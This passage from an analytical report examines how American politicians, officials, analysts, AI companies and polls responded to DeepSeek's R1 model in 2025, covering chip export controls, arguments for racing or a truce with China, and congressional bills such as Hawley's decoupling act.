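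The higher estimates instead supported the view that cutting off DeepSeek's supply of American chips could still hurt it. If DeepSeek had spent more than a billion dollars on servers, it was a well-funded laboratory with a large supply of those chips. Fist similarly used the cost trend to defend export controls, which Amodei also supported. People who held this view could be calm about the present lead and still want escalation to preserve it.

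DeepSeek was accused of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of American ones, which made R1 look like the result of theft rather than clever engineering. The House Select Committee on China took up the charge in its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, and Patel and colleagues expected American companies to start checking their customers' identities. The accusation made DeepSeek look more hostile but less likely to win, because if it had depended on copying, it would have needed American companies to build each new model first, and copying alone would not have put China ahead.

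## What the president, officials and members of Congress said

Between January and April 2025, Trump, Schumer and Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, all called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", but they meant different things by it. Trump wanted companies to compete harder, Schumer wanted Congress to pass laws and invest, and Babin wanted lower taxes and fewer rules. Speakers' requests and promises are therefore a better guide than the phrase itself to whether they were calm or alarmed.

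### Trump and his officials

Trump first reacted to DeepSeek near the end of a long speech to House Republicans in Florida on 27 January. In the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), he uses the word "positive" four times about DeepSeek's cheaper method, but he was less sure the method was real, saying "nobody really knows". He said Americans "always have the ideas" and promised to "unleash our tech companies". He did not call for restrictions on Chinese AI, so the passage fits the competitive reading.

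Trump also threatened chip tariffs in that speech, but the transcript suggests that the threat wasn't a reaction to DeepSeek. He made it before his remarks on DeepSeek and didn't mention AI at that point. Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* treated the threat as part of his reaction to DeepSeek.

On 7 February Trump told a reporter in the Oval Office that DeepSeek was not a national security threat. In the full answer, recorded in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan* (2025), he again added a condition, saying Americans would benefit from cheaper AI "if it's correct what's going on now". Neither he nor the reporter mentioned the new House bill, but Scripps News' *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns* reported the remark alongside it, which makes the remark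 look like a rebuff to the bill's sponsors. The Internet Governance Project called the answer "forthright" and took it as a signal about AI policy, but a few sentences between questions about Gaza and car tariffs are weak evidence for that.

Other people in the administration were more guarded. On 28 January the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeated Trump's phrase "wake-up call" and said that the National Security Council was examining DeepSeek, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). The review is weak evidence of alarm, because a government would probably order one for any foreign app that became popular so quickly.

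David Sacks, the AI adviser, said he was confident in the United States but that "we can't be complacent". He complained about Biden's safety rules because China had imposed nothing similar, but Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Sacks also accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in an interview with Fox News, but gave no details of the evidence, Fortune (2025) reported.

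Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, expressed the clearest alarm in the administration at his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January. The Commerce Department runs export controls. Lutnick said DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the rules, and that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us". He promised a "very strong" response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

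At the same hearing, John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, doubted that China had built a better and cheaper model. "It's easy to be cheaper if you steal it," Lutnick replied, according to a transcript Curtis's office published. He also agreed with Curtis that regulation was holding American technology companies back. Lutnick therefore combined two compatible remedies, the alarmed one abroad and the competitive one at home.

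But his explanation of the low cost conflicts with Trump's expectation that American companies would copy DeepSeek's savings. If DeepSeek was cheap only because it had copied stronger models, a company that already had the strongest model could not save money the same way.

Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He set out four aims: to keep American AI the world's first choice, avoid heavy regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and protect workers. He described the United States as the leader in AI and said the most powerful systems would be built there with American chips.

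Later in the speech, Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI for censorship and surveillance, and that some authoritarian governments had stolen it to strengthen their armed forces. He said the administration would block such efforts (the passage is reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). This was an alarmed passage in a mostly competitive speech. Vance was selling American technology to foreign governments, so he had little reason to dwell on how good the rival product had become.

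### Congress in the first two weeks

On the day of Trump's Florida speech, House Speaker Mike Johnson accused China of stealing intellectual property and trying to "get a leg up on us on AI". He called this a "serious threat", Mintz reported, but proposed no response himself and left that to Trump. Johnson was on stage that evening when Trump called DeepSeek's method a positive.

Several members of Congress proposed restrictions. Moolenaar, the chair of the House Select Committee on China, wanted stronger controls on the technologies DeepSeek depended on. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sought to end American cooperation with China on AI. Hawley said that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*.

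Hawley then joined Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, in a letter to Lutnick on 3 February. Warren and Hawley (2025) called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and complained that "multiple administrations" had given in to lobbying by chipmakers. They asked Lutnick to do four things:

- strengthen Biden's diffusion rule, which Nvidia wanted Trump to weaken or repeal;
- restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China;
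- make American companies check their customers more carefully, to stop smuggling;
- blacklist CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips.

The senators' letter fits the alarmed reading better than any other statement from these weeks. They wrote that R1 "rivals leading U.S. models" and asked for measures that would make the next Chinese model harder to build. They also wanted to slow China's use of the models it already had. The H20 chip is mainly useful for running trained models, and the senators argued that China's supply of such chips would determine how fast its army and security services could adopt AI.

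Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was alarmed but wanted a different remedy. In a speech the day after the crash, published by the Senate Democrats as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said that if America fell behind on AI it would "fall behind everywhere". He called DeepSeek "jarring" but said it was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached artificial general intelligence first. He asked Republicans to help him pass laws and make the investments needed to win.

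Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) found a wider range of views among other senators. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wondered whether DeepSeek was as powerful as claimed, but still wanted to keep China from getting the best American models. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought the United States was "on the right track". He wanted incentives to keep companies building in America, because China was "very aggressive" and "we have to stay ahead". John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, suggested that China might be lying about the model, but thought that if it was genuine, its openness was "good news" because American companies could build on it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blamed Biden.

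Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, used the phrase "a five-alarm national security fire" to promote the bill that he and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, had introduced to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Both men were talking about the Chinese government getting hold of Americans' data, not about China catching up in AI.

### The April hearing

Members of Congress had had ten weeks to consider R1 when the House Science Committee's research subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April. Hendrix and Lennett (2025) reproduce the opening statements in *Transcript*. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican in the chair, called R1 a "concerning milestone" because, he said, it was the first reasoning model from outside America. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Obernolte feared that the DeepSeek app would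 give the Chinese Communist Party access to Americans' data, and to more of it once people let AI manage their money and health records.

Obernolte also saw a "silver lining" in the possibility that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Sacks had alleged, because it would mean that China still depended on American inventions. He added that a new open-weight model from Google reportedly achieved 98 percent of R1's performance at 3 percent of the cost. Several witnesses seem to have been less reassured. According to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025), they warned against dismissing China's progress as imitation and testified that its companies were making real breakthroughs.

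Obernolte and Babin both feared that Chinese open-weight models could become the foundation of the world's AI systems, which would mean China had matched America or overtaken it. Banning DeepSeek's app would do nothing to prevent this, yet neither man proposed banning the weights in his opening statement. Their remedies were mostly meant to help America compete. Obernolte wanted light regulation and a public computing service for researchers. Babin said that America could not beat China by imitating it and rejected "market-corrupting subsidies".

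The Democrats used the occasion to attack Trump's treatment of science. Haley Stevens said the country now had "a real competitor" and was firing its scientists. Zoe Lofgren, the full committee's senior Democrat, thought targeted export controls were necessary but not enough. She reminded the committee that the National Science Foundation had been on track to spend about $750 million on AI-related research, and accused the administration of "actively sabotaging our leadership".

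Later that month the House Select Committee published a report on DeepSeek, which Moolenaar presented with the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) summed up its charges in a letter to Lutnick the following January, saying that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored its answers, stole from American AI companies and ran on restricted Nvidia chips. Only the last two charges have much to do with how China caught up.

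### Parties and offices compared

The table sorts the speakers by what they asked for. Johnson and Cruz are missing because they made no clear request.

| Speaker | Party and role | Main request or promise | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Republican, president | Companies compete harder and cut costs | Competitive |
| Sacks | Trump's AI adviser | Fewer rules for American AI | Competitive |
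| Vance | Republican, vice president | Sell American AI abroad, regulate lightly | Competitive |
| Rounds | Republican, Senate | Incentives to build in America | Competitive |
| Cornyn | Republican, Senate | Build on DeepSeek's open model | Competitive |
| Obernolte | Republican, House | Light rules, public computing for research | Mixed |
| Babin | Republican, House | Lower taxes, fewer rules | Mixed |
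| Stevens | Democrat, House | Protect research funding | Mixed |
| Lutnick | Commerce nominee | Tougher chip controls | Alarmed |
| Moolenaar | Republican, House | Tougher chip controls | Alarmed |
| Hawley | Republican, Senate | Tougher chip controls, no cooperation | Alarmed |
| Warren | Democrat, Senate | Tougher chip controls | Alarmed |
| Warner | Democrat, Senate | Keep the best models from China | Alarmed |
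| Schumer | Democrat, Senate | Laws and investment to win | Alarmed |
| Lofgren | Democrat, House | Chip controls and research funding | Alarmed |
| LaHood | Republican, House | Ban on government devices | Alarmed about data |
| Gottheimer | Democrat, House | Ban on government devices | Alarmed about data |

Republicans' reactions in the table vary widely, while no Democrat's fits the competitive reading. This may be because Democrats were in opposition, not because they were more afraid of China. An opposition party gains little by telling the country that all is well. In 1957, too, it was Democrats who attacked a Republican president for being too relaxed about Sputnik.

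The parties differed much more over domestic policy than over chip controls. At home, Republicans mostly blamed regulation and Democrats mostly blamed cuts to research, although the computing service backed by Obernolte, a Republican, would also have needed public support. On chip controls, Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, signed the same four requests.

Trump was calmer than most of the members of Congress in the table, but Lutnick sounded much like Moolenaar. People's responsibilities seem to have mattered more than which branch of government they worked in. Sacks's job was to help the AI industry grow, Lutnick was about to take charge of export controls, and Moolenaar's committee exists to investigate China. On 28 January Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that national security officials would be less positive about DeepSeek than people interested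 in the technology. Lutnick's testimony the next day fits that prediction fairly well.

### Did anyone say that parity lowered the stakes?

Most of the speakers in the table talked about winning. Trump wanted companies "competing to win", Schumer wanted the investments "necessary for the U.S. to win", and Lofgren wanted to "win the AI race". No one in the table suggested that neither side could win decisively.

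The politicians who sounded relaxed had other reasons. Trump liked the lower cost, Rounds thought America was ahead, and Cornyn saw free technology that American companies could use. Eisenhower was calm about Sputnik for much the same reason as Rounds was about R1. This sort of calm would presumably disappear if leaders came to think America was behind.

Nobody in the table proposed talks with China because of R1. Curtis came closest when he told Lutnick that he wanted "a really productive relationship with China". But he thought this was impossible until somebody held China accountable, and he cited DeepSeek as an example of the problem. Lutnick answered with "reciprocity", meaning America should treat China as China treated America.

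Trump was open to some deals with Beijing. In the same speech in which he welcomed DeepSeek's method, he described a fentanyl deal that he said he had nearly completed with President Xi Jinping in his first term, but he did not suggest one on AI. Vance spoke at a summit of governments that was a natural place to raise shared limits, since an earlier meeting had been about safety, but he opened by setting safety aside. His opening gave little sign of the fear of a shared disaster that makes agreements between evenly matched rivals easier.

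This evidence comes from statements that journalists quoted or officials' and members' offices published, mostly in the three weeks after the crash, and from the opening statements in April. These sources capture outspoken people better than quiet ones. A member of Congress who found parity reassuring had little to gain from a press release about it, and officials' private advice to the president is not on the public record. It's safe to say that none of these prominent speakers argued for the calm reading, though some people in Washington may well have held it.

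### What the same people had said before

Schumer told the Senate on 27 January that DeepSeek's announcement was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the last Congress. That Congress had ended before DeepSeek released R1, so he probably meant that R1 proved him right. He spoke of "today's announcement" a week after the release, which suggests that the share prices or the app had caught his attention.

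He had also called for government action before R1. While he was still majority leader, he held a series of meetings on AI with outside experts. After the second meeting, in a floor speech that the Senate Democrats published, he called innovation "our north star for AI" and said the main lesson of the meetings was that government had to be involved. After the crash he again described innovation as his north star and asked for government action, now with R1 as an added argument.

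Others also restated positions they already held. Days after an executive order made American dominance in AI official policy, Trump promised that America would "dominate the future". Obernolte had introduced his bill for a public computing service before. Lofgren (2025) said her committee had known in the last Congress that American leadership was under threat, and that the threat was now "plain as day". She may have become more confident in a conclusion she had already reached.

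Some of these statements may have been sincere, since people who had long expected China to catch up could see R1 as confirmation. But a study that counted alarmed speeches only after 27 January would attribute years-old opinions to R1.

Selective quotation can also misrepresent how leaders reacted. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* argues that officials responded to R1 with "securitized rhetoric", language that turns an issue into a matter of national security. It is an opinion article and quotes only a few politicians. It includes Trump's "wake-up call" remark and his promise to dominate the future, but omits his four uses of "positive" in the same few paragraphs. Someone who read only this article would think Trump was considerably more alarmed than he sounded in Florida.

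To count reactions fairly, researchers would need to select speeches by a fixed rule, such as including every speech in the *Congressional Record* that mentions DeepSeek, and compare them with mentions of Chinese AI from the months before. At least two people would need to classify each passage independently, recording the speaker's tone separately from the proposed remedy. Otherwise, Babin's speech could be classified as alarmed or competitive depending on which paragraph the reader focused on.

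Even a perfect count would measure only public statements, which commit speakers to little and may not reflect their views. Lutnick needed senators' votes, Vance wanted foreign customers, and Gottheimer had a bill to promote. Trump had good reason to sound untroubled on the day of the crash. At the end of that week, Mintz saw no sign that Congress would speed up AI legislation despite the speeches, although Hawley had already introduced his bill.

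Statements that carried political risk deserve more weight. Hawley asked a president of his own party to strengthen a Biden rule that the country's most valuable chip company wanted withdrawn. Lutnick, who was about to gain the power to impose controls, promised tougher ones to the senators who would later oversee him.

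## What analysts, companies and polls said

None of the prominent politicians who discussed R1 in early 2025 argued that parity made the race less important, but a few people outside government did. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, made this argument most fully six weeks after R1's release, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They wrote that if the United States and China are level, the two countries "should race less rather than more".

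### The case for calling off the race

Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly race an opponent who has all ten miles to go. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, because either could easily lose.

Some invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose each country values dominating the other at 100, being dominated at −200, and a truce in which both develop AI together at 20. If its chance of winning is p, racing is worth

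100p − 200(1 − p) = 300p − 200.

Racing is worth more than the truce's 20 only if p, the chance of winning, is above about 73 percent. A country with a 95 percent chance gets 85 from racing and should refuse a truce. At 50 percent, racing is worth −50, so the country should accept. A leader that had no interest in talks may therefore want them once a rival catches up.

Goldstein and Salib accept that if no truce is available and the only options are winning and losing, runners who are level should "run like mad". Several formal race models also predict this when a rival catches up.

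They also answer the objection that an AI race has no finishing line and a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards. In their example, AI that is 5 percent better than the rival's brings a 5 percent gain, while AI 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. They reply that increasing rewards give a country that is already ahead a reason to push on, but that countries that are level gain the least from each extra step, and that the rival can cancel this gain by investing just as much.

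The first half of that reply is weak. The first five points of lead bring a gain of only 5, but a country needs them to reach the next five, which bring another 15, and a government that plans ahead would count both gains. The second half is better, but it assumes that the rival can match the investment, and export controls are meant to prevent that.

Goldstein and Salib propose a truce built on a joint laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive and equal shares of control and profit. Both countries would get the most powerful AI at the same time, so neither would be tempted to attack before the other caught up. Each would still suspect the other of racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib think the most powerful systems will need industrial sites too large to hide, and they cite New START, the nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's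 arsenals. They acknowledge that those inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their plan also requires the laboratory to stay ahead of every private company, but they leave open how it would do so.

### Other reasons to expect no winner

On 21 January, the day after R1's release, Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, and Paul Triolo, a China analyst, wrote in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models "has essentially disappeared" and that large supplies of chips no longer gave America a lasting advantage. Their argument went further than the evidence, since OpenAI had already announced o3.

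Triolo's later essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, depends less on the size of the gap. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance. Triolo argued that this belief is dangerous even if it is false. A government that expects its rival to gain such an advantage might attack the rival's data centres first, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. A closer race would make it harder for either side to tell who was about to win.

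Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, agreed that neither country was likely to achieve a lasting monopoly on very powerful AI. He advised planning for a world in which several major powers had it. But in the same interview, *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), he predicted that R1 would "only intensify the race dynamics", and he still supported export controls. He thought R1 had damaged the hope that controls could keep China from training any highly capable model, but not the more modest hope that they could slow the spread of AI through China's economy and army. He accepted the main premise of the calm reading and rejected the policy that Goldstein and Salib drew from it.

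His colleague Matt Sheehan pointed to an opposite effect. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Beijing believed it had roughly caught up in AI, and that confidence contributed to its crackdown on Chinese technology companies. ChatGPT shook that confidence, and Beijing eased its rules for generative AI. Sheehan thought R1's success might eventually make the government feel secure enough to tighten control again, which could slow China's progress.

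The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is often cited on this side, but his best-known argument predates R1. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast from the month before R1's release, he called China "very much a fast follower" and argued that spreading a technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. An interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) describes a "diffusion marathon" that will last decades. On this view, a single model release by any country settles little. But there is still a race to win, so Ding's argument is much less calming about China than about R1.

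### Amodei's case for chip controls

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the best-known alarmed argument within days of the crash. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, reasons as follows:

1. When better methods make training cheaper, companies put the savings into better models, so spending on the best models keeps rising.
2. AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
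3. American companies will have the chips. China's own chips won't be good enough any time soon, so it needs American ones.
4. If China gets them, two powers will have this AI. If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will, at least for a while.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting them.

Amodei warns that the United States and China might not stay balanced even if their AI were equally good, because China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses and already has a large industrial base. He also argues that a country briefly ahead could turn its lead into a "durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI.

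Amodei was much less certain about a durable American advantage than about the chips. He called it only a possibility and said it was unclear whether an American monopoly would last. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy institute, doubts that it would, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind any American breakthrough. America did not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the first country to gain it might soon have to share it.

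Others objected to the choice between two worlds. A writer at 404 Media would reluctantly prefer an American "AI dystopia" to a Chinese one but denied that these were the only options. A Chinese engineer, in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, replied that export controls could change the pace of AI development but could not stop AI from spreading. This does not rebut Amodei, who wants a delay of a few years at the right moment. Horowitz, in the collection of responses edited by Froman, similarly described controls as a way to gain time.

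Amodei also argued that R1 did not prove the export controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had tens of thousands of chips, some probably smuggled, and in his view the controls could never have prevented that. He thought $1 billion of trade could be hidden, but not $100 billion. He wanted Washington to ban exports of the H20 chip to China as well.

Goldstein and Salib agree with Amodei, whose analysis they cite, that R1 was no great leap, and that losing the race could be disastrous. They disagree with him about whether America can get its lead back. In the invented example above, controls that raised America's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent would make racing worth 40, twice as much as the truce. On these numbers Washington would be right to refuse the truce, but they leave out Triolo's worry that a country facing defeat might attack.

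Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors while doing it little harm. But Amodei had called for stronger controls before R1 was released, so he didn't invent the argument in response to a new competitor. He also wrote that he was concerned about the Chinese government that DeepSeek's researchers answer to, and did not see the researchers themselves as adversaries.

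### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI was harsher about DeepSeek in the proposals it sent to the White House on 13 March 2025, in response to a call for ideas for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It said the danger was that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand and that the Communist Party could force the company to manipulate its models.

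A government can have the power to force a company to obey without running it. Goodrich had concluded a month earlier that DeepSeek had no strong connection to the Chinese state. The data argument also applies mainly to DeepSeek's app, not to downloaded copies of the model.

OpenAI was unimpressed by R1 itself, which it rated "at best on par with several US models", but treated it as evidence that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Its main requests were:

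- exemption from state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government;
- freedom to train AI on copyrighted material;
- a looser version of Biden's diffusion rule, with more countries in the most trusted group and no caps on how much computing power they could buy;
- bans in trusted countries on Huawei's AI chips and on Chinese models that threaten privacy and security;
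- more data centres and energy, and faster adoption of AI by the government.

Although the submission describes China with alarm, only the bans it proposes are aimed at China. The other requests would lower OpenAI's costs or bring it customers, and DeepSeek had just undercut its prices by a factor of 27. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in funding. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

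OpenAI made a serious argument that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they could slow only the American side. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replied that the speed gained would not be worth much. By his figures, the difference in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gave up its safety rules to get ahead might lose the lead within months and still lack the rules. Abiri's two percent comes from test scores, which can understate a gap on harder tasks, but his argument depends only on leads being short.

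Other companies' views on chips also tended to match their business interests. Transformer reports that Nvidia, which wanted to sell to China, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the research institutes that shaped Biden's chip controls. Most participants in the debate had some interest in it, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

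### Fewer rules and more American open models

Kat Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that most countries want useful AI soon and can do a lot with existing chips and open models. She warned that by restricting China's access to chips, America risked teaching it to make the cheap AI that those countries would buy. Her colleague Rush Doshi answered that DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes in the export controls. He thought that the facts, once known, might show that the controls needed strengthening.

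At CSIS, Atalan took a position between them. He noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced models to match o1 at about the same time as R1. He suspected that Beijing had coordinated the releases, though he offered little evidence beyond the timing. Although that suspicion sounds alarmed, he recommended tax breaks for investment in open-source AI and narrower, better-enforced export controls. The diffusion rule had put about 150 countries in a middle group with limited access to American chips, and he expected some of them to turn to China.

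On 9 August 2025, David Sacks of the White House posted that fears of a runaway AI had proved wrong. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it. Sacks reasoned that if an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave all others behind, the leading models should be drifting apart. Instead, he said, they were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", and companies kept overtaking one another. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation because competition was strong and no single company or AI held all the power.

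Of the politicians and officials who had spoken about R1, Sacks now came closest to being calm about a rival catching up. He welcomed near-equality among five American companies because it made a decisive lead less likely, but he did not extend the point to China. He mentioned China only as a leader in open-source models, which he thought could offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He wanted more American companies to make them. He also wrote twice that competition helps "America win the AI race".

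Transformer quotes Sacks as defining victory in the AI race as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Market share can be worth having even if nobody can gain a decisive lead, so an official can be relaxed about runaway AI and still want to beat China.

The clustering argument is based on current models, but Amodei was writing about AI that did not exist yet, and models that are level today could separate once AI does much of the research. Sacks conceded that the situation "could change". Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was warning that pessimism about AI could lose America the race. He too has a financial interest, since Transformer lists him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which develop AI.

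### Facts, finishing lines and China's intentions

The authors' estimates of how close China was do surprisingly little to explain what they wanted.

| | How close was China? | Could a lead become lasting? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | Possibly a generation behind | Yes, so losing is dangerous | Joint laboratory |
| Graylin and Triolo | Level | No | Cooperation |
| Winter-Levy | Level with o1 | Unlikely | Chip controls, planning for several AI powers |
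| Amodei | 7–10 months behind, judging by V3 | Possibly | Tighter chip controls |
| OpenAI | Behind, but gaining | Unclear | Fewer rules at home, some bans abroad |
| Sacks | Not estimated | Not on the evidence so far | American open models, fewer rules |

The cost of R1 mattered mainly to the argument over chip controls. Doshi described one camp that thought DeepSeek had hidden chips, so the controls still worked, and another that thought DeepSeek had innovated around the controls, so they were a mistake. Amodei, who belonged to neither camp, accepted DeepSeek's figures, thought the cost was roughly in line with the trend, and still wanted the controls.

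The authors disagree more deeply about whether AI has a winner-takes-all point. R1 could not settle this, because a Chinese model catching up with o1 shows that a lead in ordinary models is short but can't show what happens once AI improves itself. Some writers with government experience have since moved away from the idea of a single finish line. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (July 2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre still want America to win, but they argue that there are at least five races, including races to integrate AI into the economy and the armed forces.

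OpenAI wrote that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer traces the date to a 2017 Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but its more recent evidence suggests that China had other priorities. China's main national AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence and focuses on using AI in industry. Nor had Beijing gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would probably require. This evidence weakens the claim that China was racing toward the same goal as Silicon Valley. It has less bearing on Amodei's argument, which is about what Beijing could do with powerful AI once it had it. Sheehan pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, was himself committed to artificial general intelligence.

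### Polls of the public

Three 2025 polls asked Americans about foreign progress in AI: Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025), Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) and the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
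|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPP, for Issues & Insights | 29–31 January | 1,478 adults | Concern about China "potentially surpassing the U.S. in artificial intelligence development" | 28% very, 32% somewhat, 28% not very or not at all |
| Morning Consult, for ARI | 13–15 February | 2,076 registered voters | View of China "bringing its latest models on par with those developed in the U.S." | 47% threat to national security, 30% threat to the economy, 23% not concerned |
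| Verasight | 30 July–4 August | 1,509 Americans | Concern about "Foreign nations winning the AI race" | 33% extremely or very, 27% somewhat, 30% not at all |

Only Morning Consult asked about parity. It told people that China had caught up, then let them choose between two kinds of threat and "not concerned". Someone who thought parity made the race less dangerous could only choose "not concerned", as could people who doubted that China had caught up or had no interest in AI. The poll therefore can't show how many Americans found parity reassuring.

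The polling does show support for escalation. About 72 percent agreed that America should "restrict chip sales to China to prevent them from developing advanced AI", although the pollsters began the question by telling them that China relied on American-designed chips. In the TIPP poll, 54 percent wanted the government to invest more in AI to stay competitive with China, and 30 percent did not. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about China pulling ahead, by 68 to 58 percent. Among politicians, Democrats had sounded more alarmed than Republicans. This difference from the public supports the idea that Democrats in Congress sounded more alarmed because they were in opposition.

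Few of these answers could have been about R1 in particular, and most people were probably giving their opinion of China. Two and a half weeks after Nvidia's crash, ARI found that 57 percent of voters had never heard of DeepSeek and only 7 percent were familiar with it.

By 2026, 36 percent of Americans believed China was ahead in AI and 12 percent believed the United States was, with a third unsure, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. Yet only 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. As after Sputnik, many people could think a rival was ahead without being especially afraid.

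People who already use AI were even more relaxed. Jiang (2025) reported in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* that 71 percent of the Americans in a survey of more than 1,000 users worldwide were willing to use Chinese models. More than half of the American and European respondents would do so only if the models ran on computers outside Chinese control, so they seem to have worried more about their data than about Chinese progress.

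None of these polls surveyed officials, congressional staff or policy experts as a group. A survey of those people before and after R1 would be the most direct evidence of whether seeing a rival catch up calmed or alarmed American leaders, but none is known. Published arguments can't replace such a survey, because people who write about a race with China for a living are more likely than most officials to have made up their minds.

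## What Congress and the agencies did: bills, investigations and bans

The federal government's most lasting response to DeepSeek was to remove it from federal computers, which took from January 2025 to October 2026. Private companies and individuals remained free to use the same models throughout. Congress passed none of the three main bills against DeepSeek or Chinese AI, but it put two DeepSeek provisions into the annual defence law.

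Most of these measures protect data or government computers, and they would make sense even against a mediocre Chinese app. Others try to stop Chinese AI from improving by cutting it off from chips, money or research partners. Only this second group is good evidence that leaders feared a rival catching up, and Washington proposed more of these measures than it kept.

### Hawley's bill to cut off Chinese AI

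Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, two days after the crash. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), linked the bill to DeepSeek, a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" that had sent technology shares plummeting. But the bill does not name DeepSeek, and it contains no protections for Americans' personal data.

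The full text is in AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and bills. It contains four main prohibitions:

- **Imports:** From 180 days after the bill became law, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property developed in China.
- **Exports:** From the same date, nobody could export such things to China. The definition of technology includes chips, operating systems and cloud computing made to run AI, so Nvidia would have lost the whole Chinese market for AI chips.
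- **Research:** Americans could not do AI research in China or work on it with any Chinese university, company or government body. They could not exchange information about AI research with them either.
- **Investment:** After a year, Americans could not knowingly own part of a Chinese AI company, or lend to it, if it helped the Chinese military, developed surveillance or had a part in human rights abuses.

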